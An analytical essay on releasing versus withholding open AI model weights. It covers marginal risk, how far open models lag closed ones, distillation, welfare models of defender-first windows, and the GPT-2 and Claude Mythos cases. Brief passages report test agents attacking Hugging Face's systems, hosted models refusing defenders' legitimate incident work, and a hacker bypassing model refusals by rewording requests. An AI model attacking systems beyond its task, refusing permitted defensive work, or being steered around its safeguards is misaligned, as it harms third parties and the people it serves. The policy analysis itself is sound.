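The letter concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But it argues that closed models aren't safe either, because attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If a few closed models hold most of the capability, each one becomes a single point of failure. Customers may also become locked in to one provider and lose the knowledge they have built up on its system. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June had just shown the risk of such dependence.

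The signatories have financial interests. Seger explains on Hear This Idea that a company may give a product away to sell what goes with it, much as a ketchup company would like burgers to be cheap. Nvidia sells chips, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, so all three can profit when good models are free. This is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make them false. Anthropic, which disagrees with part of the letter, also has a financial interest because it makes its money from closed models.

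People outside the letter have stated the worry about power more strongly. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns that an institution which controls access to the most advanced technology can begin to see itself as the technology's governor. David Siegel of the investment firm Two Sigma, writing in Fortune (2026), accepts that publishing a model is different from publishing a paper, because the model is the capability itself. But he notes that closed models leak too, and he objects to a few firms deciding what everyone else may build. Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release, but worries that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy would leave other organisations dependent on systems they can't inspect. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for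 American AI leadership* (2026) adds that if American rules penalise open models, other countries will take the lead in making them, and that lead could be hard to win back.

Withholding weights also prevents some research, because outsiders need them to examine a model's internal workings or test new safeguards on it. Seger credits open communities with finding ways to fit the abilities of very large models into much smaller ones. Most of this research is probably delayed rather than lost, and a provider can give trusted researchers special access. Seger also points out that someone who wants to misuse a model mainly needs the weights, while researchers often need the training code and documentation as well. A company that publishes only the weights may therefore create most of the risk without giving researchers all they need.

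Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He denied ever wanting a ban and agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would use AI to gain "permanent military superiority", which would also be an irreversible concentration of power. He thinks open weights are irrelevant to this risk because a government may train the most dangerous model in secret. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that he called the choice between wide distribution and regulation that concentrates power a false one.

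Amodei instead wants mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. For an open model, this means a short wait with a test at the end, so it has the same weaknesses as the worked example. It works only if the tests catch most of the dangerous models and foreign developers take part. Amodei accepts that testing would need to be global and include China. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because China has its own interest in preventing them.

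In the example, waiting beats publishing by 0.4, so the argument about power justifies publishing only if withholding does lasting damage of more than 0.4 on average. A 5% chance of a loss of 10 would be enough. But only the damage that publication would have prevented should count. One more open model is unlikely to make much difference to who controls AI when several good ones are already available. It would matter more if the model were far ahead of the others, but publishing it would also be most dangerous then. The letter's argument is stronger against a lasting policy of withholding than against withholding one model, because a policy affects every later model.

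### Whether a withheld model can still come out

Seger worries that control of powerful models may end up with a few companies or with the wrong people, but she argues that developers don't have to choose between these risks once and for all. A developer can keep a model closed while people study its effects, then release it later, but it can't recall the weights after releasing them. A government can also curb concentrated power by breaking up a company or regulating its prices, whereas no court can delete every copy of a file. So when both kinds of damage are equally likely and equally bad, it makes sense to withhold first.

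The reply is weaker if the company withholding the model prefers to keep it. Society benefits from having the choice, but the company makes it and may earn more by never publishing. Seger suspects that some developers publish early versions to get people used to their products and will charge for the better ones later. If a company learns after a year that its model is safe, it can no longer publicly cite safety as a reason to withhold it, but it may still have a strong commercial reason. A promise to publish would be more convincing if it included a date and the test results that would settle the matter, preferably judged by someone outside the company.

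A late release may also be worth much less than an early one. If the model is dated by the second year and brings society only half the benefit it would have brought when new, waiting is worth 0.45, slightly less than publishing at once. Models can become dated quickly. Z.ai announced a successor to GLM-5.2 within about two months. Publishing an old model also doesn't return the customers and money that its owner gained in the meantime. A hospital that has spent a year building its records system around one provider's model may not rebuild it just because the weights are now free.

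Keeping a model secret could be as irreversible as publishing it if a company or government used the model to become so powerful that no court or competitor could challenge it and nobody could force a later release. There is little sign that any company is close to this, and requiring companies to keep weights private but allow outside inspections would reduce the danger. But someone who thinks this outcome is about as likely as a catastrophe from open weights can't decide against release only because weights can't be recalled.

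## The argument that someone else will release it anyway

A developer can accept that publishing weights is irreversible and still think this hardly matters, because somebody else is about to publish a model that is just as good. The argument assumes that other people already have the capability or soon will, and that one more release therefore adds little risk. If both premises are true, it matters little that the release can't be undone, because the risk it permanently adds is small.

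Uren (2026) reasoned similarly in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and advising governments to put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing networks. Uren's examples include a young hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Together, the models flagged only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got around those by rewording his requests. Uren thinks the hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open model.

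### What a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) gave this debate its main term, marginal risk, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The marginal risk of open models is how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. If a model recites facts about a pathogen that anyone can read on Wikipedia, its marginal risk is low, even if the answer looks alarming.

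Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing how much risk open models add. An analyst first names the threat and the people who might carry it out, then estimates the risk that exists without open models, and then lists the defences already in place. The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models increase the risk. The last two are to ask how easily new defences could deal with the increase, and to state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

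They also tried the method on two threats. They found a considerable marginal risk for fake nude images, because people can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and good defences are hard to find. They found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this and nobody had shown attackers succeeding with open models. The second finding is now out of date about what open models can do. It also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and a developer can undermine that advantage by publishing the best tool.

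How much a release adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. GLM-5.2 adds a lot to what a hacker can do with a search engine, less to what the man in Addis Ababa could do with hosted models, and almost nothing if an equally good open model is already available. Only the comparison with another open model supports the conclusion that irreversibility hardly matters, because the substitute has to be as hard to recall as the release itself. A release that adds little beyond today's hosted models may add much more once their providers improve the filters.

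Marginal risk leaves out the benefits of publishing and the downsides of not publishing, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of yet. Kapoor and colleagues did not offer it as a complete rule for deciding what to release.

### How far behind open models are

The evidence that others will soon have a capability is fairly good. In July 2026 AISI matched each leading open model with a closed model that did about as well on hacking tests, then counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where AISI considers its evidence weaker, GLM-5.2 matched a model from nearly seven months earlier. The gap for open models released between January and September 2025 was six to ten months.

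Other evaluators have measured overall ability. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, and Brand and Lambert (2026) reported in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that CAISI had found the gap was widening. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap for that model. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, puts the typical gap at about four months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The most recent estimates are in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

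| Open model | Ability tested | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Overall | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Overall | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Overall | 95 days | Raschka |
| Best open models (September) | Overall | About 4 months | Mozilla |
| GLM-5.3 (as of October) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
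| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | Overall | 64 days | Raschka |

These figures differ partly because they measure the lag up to different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had come out in those 29 days. AISI counted up to the open model's release, while Epoch counted up to October, some weeks after GLM-5.3 came out. So Epoch's larger number does not mean that the gap in hacking ability has grown since July.

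The measured lag also depends on the test. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, on purpose or by accident, so lags measured with them may be too short.

An overall score can also hide a large gap in the ability that worries people. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind by Raschka's measure. But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it did not write an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. AISI warns against applying its hacking figures to other abilities, so the lag in biology could be quite different. All these comparisons are with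 announced models, and some developers may have had better ones in private.

Open models seem to follow the closed leaders by roughly two to eight months. Whether this supports a release depends on who is making it. When Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, Ergo was 175 days behind the closed leaders, and anyone could already download the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro. The argument is close to its strongest in that case, provided that Ergo has no unusual dangerous skill. If Anthropic had published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model at the time, the argument would have been close to its weakest, because no open model was as good.

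### How the others catch up

Sometimes a rival develops and releases what a company has withheld. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones, but it kept the details secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, DeepSeek published R1, an open model of similar ability, along with a paper explaining its method.

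DeepSeek used a simple method. It gave the model problems with answers a computer could check, sampled several attempts at each, and rewarded those that did better than the group's average. Four days after the release, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, announced that a small team had reproduced the effect for less than $30. The team had only taught a small model to play a number game, which is a long way from rebuilding R1. DeepSeek had also started from a strong base model, and without one the method achieves much less. Still, other researchers tried the published method within days, whereas they had needed about four months to work out a secret one.

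Rivals can also use distillation, training one model on another's outputs. This requires only enough access to ask the model questions and record its answers, not its weights. It can take very little data and computing time. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics. The starting model was already good, so the 1,000 examples probably brought out abilities it already had rather than creating new ones.

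American officials and companies say that Chinese developers distill American models on a large scale and without permission. In 2026 the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Its developer, Z.ai, did not respond to a request for comment for Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. DeepSeek's researchers responded to a similar charge about R1 in 2025, telling reviewers for *Nature* that it had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They conceded that R1's base model had been trained on web pages, some of which contain AI-written text.

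That concession shows why such accusations are hard to settle from the model alone. A model may sound like ChatGPT because its developer copied ChatGPT, or because the internet is full of ChatGPT's writing. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's poor results on exploits support the accusation against Moonshot. This is plausible, since a copy learns only from the answers the original gives, and American providers block many hacking requests. But a model developed without copying would also do poorly if it had little training on hacking.

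If distillation does account for much of the catching up, a leading developer may be helping its rivals by selling them the answers their models learn from. Offering the model only to a few trusted customers would then lengthen the lag, although nobody seems to have measured by how much. Keeping the weights private would not lengthen it if the developer still sold access to everyone.

The remaining way for others to get a model is to steal it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation described 38 ways to do this, from bribing staff to exploiting flaws in the software that runs the model. They thought companies would need years of work and government help to withstand the most capable states. Publishing a model because a foreign spy agency would steal it anyway would also give it to criminals who could never have stolen it.

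### What a few months are worth

If a rival will release an equivalent model in five months, the value of waiting until then depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Suppose a model's weights let attackers carry out one serious attack a month until defenders have fixed the weaknesses it can find, which takes them a year. If defenders start work only when the weights become public, a five-month delay postpones the twelve attacks but prevents none. If they start when a closed version appears, and an open equivalent follows five months later, there are only seven attacks. A developer that released the weights on the first day because a rival would soon do so anyway would be responsible for the other five.

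Defenders got a head start of this kind in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a selected group of them its Claude Mythos Preview model, about five months before a comparable open model, GLM-5.3, became available. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, and the vulnerabilities were found but not necessarily fixed. Even so, the head start seems to have had some value.

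### Many small steps

If every developer compares its model with the last one released, each can truthfully say it adds little, even as the total increase becomes large. AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network illustrates this. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3, released a month later, reached step 17 and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Moonshot could have said that Kimi K3 took attackers only six steps further than a model they already had, and the next developer can use Kimi K3 as its baseline in the same way.

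Suppose 20 developers each release a model that raises the yearly chance of a disaster by half a percentage point. Each may be right that its own model's benefits are worth that increase. But together they have added ten points, which nobody decided to accept. The developers may not even notice, because people now regard the earlier releases as normal.

A government setting a rule for all 20 developers could sensibly address this by measuring every release against a fixed starting point, such as the world before any open model could complete the attack. That measure is less fair to the twentieth developer acting alone, because holding back would prevent half a point of risk, not ten. Marginal risk is the right measure of what one release does, as long as the developer also counts the release's effect on others. Rivals can fine-tune the published weights, distil from them, or feel obliged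 to publish something better, so the developer is partly responsible for the risk that the next release adds.

### Ten developers and one mistake

When several people can each take the same step alone, the step tends to happen too often, even if all of them mean well. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Each person estimates, with some error, whether the step would do more good than harm. The person who most overestimates the good acts, so the outcome depends on the group's most optimistic estimate rather than its average one.

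Suppose ten developers could each publish a model that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To bring that down to 10%, each developer would have to reduce its chance of error to about 1%. If their errors were not independent, because all ten relied on the same flawed safety test, they would all make the same decision, and the chance would be only 10%.

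The unilateralist's curse makes the argument that someone else will release it anyway both more accurate and more dangerous. If a developer has nine rivals, each with a 10% chance of publishing, there is a 61% chance that at least one of them will. In the worked example of a year's delay, publishing at once became better than waiting when that chance reached 29%, so each developer may have a sound reason to go first. But if all ten follow this reasoning, the model is certain to come out, even though each would have had a 90% chance of holding back if it had considered only the model's merits.

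Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several remedies. The developers can share their evidence before anyone acts, which brings the most optimistic estimate closer to the rest. A developer can also correct for the curse on its own. Its decision to publish changes the outcome only if all the others hold back, so it should assume they have and ask what nine competent teams might have noticed that it missed. Or the developers can agree to follow the group's judgment. If a release needed the support of two of the ten, the chance of a mistake would fall from 65% to 26%. If it needed six, the chance would be about 1 in 7,000, though a vote would not correct an error that all ten shared.

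These remedies assume that people want the best outcome for everyone and differ only in their estimates. A company that wins customers by publishing has less reason to doubt its own optimism, and a company in Beijing may not care what nine companies in California think. Deferring to the group also silences people who are right when most others are wrong. Howard Morland would probably have dropped his hydrogen bomb article if he had deferred to the physicists who warned him against it, and the article does not seem to have caused the harm they feared.

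Giving every member a veto creates the opposite problem. Suppose ten parties, such as security agencies, regulators and insurers, must all agree to a release that would do more good than harm. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they will block it about 65% of the time. The group can at least vote again next year on a model it has withheld, although whoever objected this year will quite likely object again.

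## Who is delayed when a model is withheld

Withholding a model delays only people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. An intelligence service may find a substitute within weeks, while a hospital's security team, which must follow the law and its employer's purchasing rules, may take a year. Commey built a mathematical model of this unequal delay to score four ways of releasing an AI system useful for both attack and defence.

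### Three groups and four policies

Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries have the money and skill to look for a substitute when a developer withholds the original. Opportunistic attackers will misuse a model that is free and easy to get, but won't go to much trouble for one. Distributed defenders are the many software maintainers, companies and other organisations that each protect their own systems.

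The developer chooses among four policies. Under controlled access, it keeps the weights and decides who may use the model. With a defender-first window, it gives selected defenders the model at once and publishes the weights on a fixed later date. It can also publish the weights immediately, either with safeguards built in (safeguarded open weights) or with hardly any (minimally restricted open weights).

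While the developer withholds the model, adversaries and defenders each find substitutes at a constant rate. Each group's rate is the sum of its rates for every route, including theft, leaks, distillation, independent development and a rival's release. In the baseline case, adversaries have a rate of 0.95 a year and take 1.05 years on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and take 1.43 years. Opportunistic attackers have no rate because they hardly look for substitutes. They are represented instead as a steady stream of harm that becomes substantial only when the weights are public.

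Each policy's score is its benefits minus its harms over all future years. Later years are discounted at 35% a year, so a harm one year from now counts about 30% less than the same harm today. Harm grows faster than the gap between what adversaries and defenders can do. Open releases also receive a one-time penalty for losses that arise because nobody can recall the weights. In the baseline, this penalty is 0.38 for safeguarded weights, 0.52 for minimally restricted ones and zero for controlled access.

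### Who gets more time with the capability

The central result is that withholding gives adversaries more discounted time with the capability than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster.

Suppose a developer withholds a model for good, and a group finds a substitute at time *T*. If the discount rate is *ρ*, having the capability for ever from today is worth 1/*ρ*. Having it only from time *T* onwards is worth e^(−*ρT*)/*ρ*, because the group misses the early years, which count most. Nobody knows *T* in advance, so the next step is to take an average. For a group that finds substitutes at a constant rate *λ*, the average of e^(−*ρT*) is *λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*). The group's expected discounted time with the capability is therefore

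*A* = *λ* / (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)).

Both groups have the same *ρ*, and *A* always rises when *λ* rises. So whichever group has the higher rate gets more time.

In the baseline case, compared with publishing at once, withholding a model reduces adversaries' discounted time with it by 27% and reduces it by more, 33%, for the defenders the policy is meant to protect.

This result is useful, though it amounts to little more than the faster group arriving first. It shows that the case for withholding a model depends on how quickly each side could replace it, and not only on evidence that the model is dangerous.

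The result also does not show that publishing is better, because publishing helps opportunistic attackers more than defenders, and defenders more than sophisticated adversaries. The chance that publishing today gives a group something it would otherwise still lack after *H* years is e^(−*λH*), the chance that the group has no substitute by then. After one year in the baseline case, that chance is 39% for sophisticated adversaries, 50% for defenders and nearly 100% for opportunistic attackers.

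Withholding a model can also delay adversaries more than defenders. Commey gives an example in which defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2. Publishing then adds 3.7 times as much to what adversaries can expect to have after a year as it adds for defenders. Even when adversaries find substitutes faster, publishing can help them more than defenders if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

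Some evidence suggests that defenders really are slower. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, hosted models refused to handle the attack material, so it finished the work with a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The attacker's side faced no such refusals. But this is one incident, and nobody has measured how often providers turn defenders away.

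Two assumptions in the model probably exaggerate the adversaries' advantage. The first is that the two groups find substitutes independently. In practice the most important route is a rival's open release, which reaches both groups on the same day. Adversaries would then be ahead only because of other routes, such as theft, and because some defenders are not allowed to use a foreign model. The second is that controlled access locks out most defenders. That is reasonable when a developer admits a few dozen organisations, but any company could buy access to Claude Fable 5 without seeing its weights. When a hosted model is on general sale, many defenders have the capability from the first day, although so do attackers who can get past the provider's checks.

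### The race inside a defender-first window

A window does some good only if the selected defenders finish putting protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes. Let *μ* be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, *λ* the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and *τ* the length of the window in years. The chance that the defenders make it is

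*P* = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

The fraction at the front is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Commey works through a discouraging case with a one-year window. Defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5 per year, which takes two years on average, and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4 per year, which takes three months. The fraction is 0.5/4.5, or 11.1%, and the part in brackets is about 0.99, so the chance of success is about 11%. In about eight cases out of nine, the selected defenders gain nothing from their nominal year of exclusive access.

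Extending this window would barely help, since even an endless one gives only an 11.1% chance of success. Doubling the speed of deployment raises the chance to about 20%. A developer in this position should therefore focus on helping defenders install fixes rather than on arguing for a later publication date. In the baseline case, where defenders need less than five months on average, the best window is 1.72 years and gives about a 72% chance of success.

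Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, found more consistent support for windows. They modeled a race between a defender and an attacker over a few software flaws, in which an AI laboratory decides when each side gets its newest system. They examined four upgrades from one AI model to another and ran each one 150 times with different assumed abilities. A window was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the runs. For the upgrade from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, they estimated that the ideal window was about 168 days.

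However, their attacker stays a generation behind until the laboratory publishes, and so can never find a substitute early. An early substitute is what ruins the window in the 11% case. The abilities were also estimated by five experts, all simulated by GPT-5.1.

Giving both sides a better model did little for the defender. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent, and the defender ended up about as badly off as before. The defender has to find a flaw, write a fix, test it, send it out and wait for users to install it, while the attacker needs only a working exploit. Commey's baseline leaves out this disadvantage because it assumes that everyone can use published weights effectively on the first day. In a separate check that adds delays of up to nine months, open release does worse when defenders are slower than attackers.

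### The 2,048 settings

Nobody knows the true inputs, so Commey calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations of them. Each combination sets thirteen inputs, each to a value within a chosen range.

| Policy | Baseline score | Share of settings in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
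| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

These shares are proportions of the settings tested, not probabilities, so the 43.6% for safeguarded release does not mean a 43.6% chance that it is right. The calculation spreads the settings evenly through the ranges, whether or not the values in one part of a range are more plausible than those in another. Similarly, if a coat were better than a T-shirt at 60% of the temperatures from −10 to 30 degrees, that would not mean a 60% chance of needing a coat tomorrow.

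The shares also depend on how wide the input ranges are, and Commey tried a narrower and a wider set. The ratio of the adversaries' rate to the defenders', for example, runs from 0.6 to 2.2 in the narrow set and from 0.15 to 4 in the wide one. In the paper's first version, from July 2026, which varied eleven inputs, controlled access was best in 6.25% of the settings with narrow ranges, 15.9% with the middle ranges and 30.4% with wide ones. Minimally restricted weights were best in 0.6%, 8.2% and 16.6%, respectively. The combined share for the two compromise policies fell from 93% with narrow ranges to 53% with wide ones. Much of their apparent strength therefore comes from leaving out extreme inputs, and disagreements about open weights are largely about whether those extremes are realistic.

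In the same version, controlled access was best 25.7% of the time where adversaries find substitutes slowly relative to defenders (the lowest quarter of settings), and 11.4% of the time where they find them quickly. The amount of opportunistic misuse had a much larger effect. Controlled access was best in 0.8% of the quarter with the least misuse and 38.4% of the quarter with the most. The paper is mainly about how fast sophisticated adversaries catch up, but its results depend more on how many unsophisticated people would do harm with a free download.

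The baseline also assumes that the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders. Casual attackers usually cannot remove safeguards themselves, but they can download a copy from someone who has, and Hugging Face already hosts thousands of altered models. If such copies are easy to find, the safeguards could deter far less than 62% of this misuse.

### The price of being unable to recall

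The one-time cost is the most important input for anyone who cares mainly about irreversibility, and Commey simply chose its value. The welfare model cannot be used to work out how bad it is that nobody can recall the weights, because someone has to enter that value first.

With every other input at its baseline value, the equations show that immediate safeguarded release is best if this cost is below about 0.27, a window is best from there to about 1.16, and permanent control is best above that. The baseline cost of 0.38 equals about 13 months of the benefits from a safeguarded release, and could represent a 1% chance of a disaster as bad as losing 112 years of those benefits. If the chance were 4%, the cost would be 1.52, and the developer should never publish. No such disaster has ever happened, and nobody has good enough evidence to tell whether the chance is 1% or 4%.

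The simulation also leaves out the highest costs, where this matters most. The cost goes up to 0.65 in the middle set of ranges and 0.90 in the wide one, so in the baseline case no tested value is high enough on its own to make permanent control best. None of the 2,048 settings covers the catastrophic losses that some readers fear. Commey acknowledges that the model ranks policies under stated assumptions about extreme losses and does not estimate how bad those losses would be.

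Discounting is also a problem. In the best baseline window, the developer publishes after 1.72 years, when the one-time harm from release counts 45% less. Delaying a disaster that long therefore improves the score almost as much as halving its probability. If the harm counted in full whenever the release happened, immediate safeguarded release would score better than every window in the baseline case. Some discounting makes sense if better defences will make the weights less dangerous in two years. It is harder to justify for deaths, or for uses where old weights remain just as dangerous.

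The welfare model also leaves out option value, because it assumes the developer commits to a publication date at the start and keeps to it whatever the defenders discover. If the developer could cancel or postpone publication, windows would be more valuable, and the increase would be largest when irreversible harm is a real possibility.

### What anyone has measured

Commey lists six quantities that someone would need to measure before using the model for a real decision. They include how long adversaries and defenders take to get an adequate substitute, how long access takes to become working protection, and how much harm comes from attackers who act only because an AI model is public. None has a reliable value, although there are now rough indications of a few for hacking.

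The best of these are in a review by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, of AI's effect on the search for software flaws. On twelve security tests, open models matched closed models' scores about eight months later. If adversaries could use an open model as soon as it appeared, they would need eight months on average to catch up, instead of the 1.05 years in the baseline. The same would be true of any defender free to use the model. The lag between two models also differs from the time a particular group needs to put one to use.

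A constant rate also fits an eight-month lag badly, because it makes adversaries as likely to find a substitute in the first week as in the thirtieth, and a rival that has to train a new model will almost never finish in a week. With a six-month window and the baseline rate of deployment, defenders succeed about 54% of the time if adversaries find substitutes at a constant rate and need eight months on average. If adversaries always need the full eight months, defenders succeed 71% of the time. Short windows may therefore work better than the formula implies, unless the main danger is theft, which could happen in the first week.

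The speed of deployment is harder to judge. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which gives software makers 120 days to produce a fix. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median of 101 days implied by Commey's baseline falls within that range, but a fix does nothing until users install it, and large companies can take more than six months to install one on 90% of their machines. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examines a real early-access period and has the same limitation. Firms with early access fixed flaws as quickly as before, but public records don't show whether their users installed the fixes.

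Many flaws never get fixed. When finders sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, the maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of them, compared with 58% to 94% in programmes that selected their reports carefully. The window formula leaves this out because it represents defenders as one body that is either protected or not, and that will eventually be protected. With thousands of separate organisations, the share protected when the window closes matters more than whether a typical defender finished in time.

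### An older account of the same problem

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. They were responding to OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to hold back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of the decision drew on arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after warning the software's maker. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments applied to AI, and set out the conditions the arguments depend on.

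Publishing knowledge helps attackers less if they would have discovered it anyway or heard it from each other. It also helps them less if they cannot understand it or lack the other things needed to use it. The people who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Commey's opportunistic attackers are a clear example, because they can run a published model but would never have obtained one otherwise.

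The same questions apply to defenders, along with others that the later model reduces to a few numbers. These include how many people will work on a solution once they know about the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how much it would cost to spread. A software maker can often write a patch in weeks and send it out automatically. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each affected building. Some AI misuse is even harder to fix. For example, criminals have used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

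Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. This still seems right for fraud and impersonation. It is less clear for models that find software flaws, because ordinary patches can fix those flaws. One model can be used for both purposes, so releasing its weights may help people defend software while also exposing the public to more fraud and impersonation.

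Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Commey's equations omit this effect, so they probably overstate the benefit of letting many people look for flaws and publish fixes.

The two accounts disagree most sharply about rivals. Commey counts a rival's expected release as one way people could get a substitute, so the case for withholding weakens as that release becomes more likely. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave out the argument that someone else will publish soon, and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

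That advice suits a government better than a single developer, because a government's rule can stop every developer it covers from releasing a model. The government should count only the substitutes that the rule cannot stop, such as a foreign model or a stolen copy. Adversaries would get one of these more slowly than they would get a substitute if a single company withheld its model, so a government can have good reason to require a delay that no company would have good reason to choose alone.

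## The 2026 test: Claude Mythos Preview restricted, GLM-5.3 released

The two best-known cases of a developer holding back a model for safety are GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. OpenAI chose when to end the first delay, but Anthropic did not have that control over the second because a Chinese company published GLM-5.3, a model with similar hacking skills, 143 days later.

### GPT-2

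On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model whose text could sometimes pass for a person's. It published only the smallest of the four versions at first, then released larger ones in May and August. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

None of these releases could be undone, but OpenAI could see what people did with a small model before it published a bigger one. In its post on the final release, the company reported no strong evidence of misuse. Between releases, a team at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. Researchers at Cornell University found that people considered the full model's text only slightly more credible than the August version's, and OpenAI took this as a reason to finish the release. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's writing about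 95% of the time, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

The wait may not have prevented anything. In August two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full model, which took about $50,000 of computing to train. Anyone could have used it during the last two and a half months of OpenAI's delay, and no flood of fake news followed. GPT-2 is decent evidence that a developer can learn by releasing smaller models first, but poor evidence about whether waiting protects people, because the model turned out not to be very dangerous.

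### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview was a more serious test because it could find flaws in real software and write working attacks on them. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) recounts that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software first. The programme later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

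Glasswing gave defenders access first, for a period with no fixed end date. That period would last until Anthropic could safely sell such a model or somebody else released one. Anthropic admitted in its 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that nobody, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it put Fable 5 on sale with new safeguards, so many defenders outside the programme could then use a model of this class, except during the shutdown.

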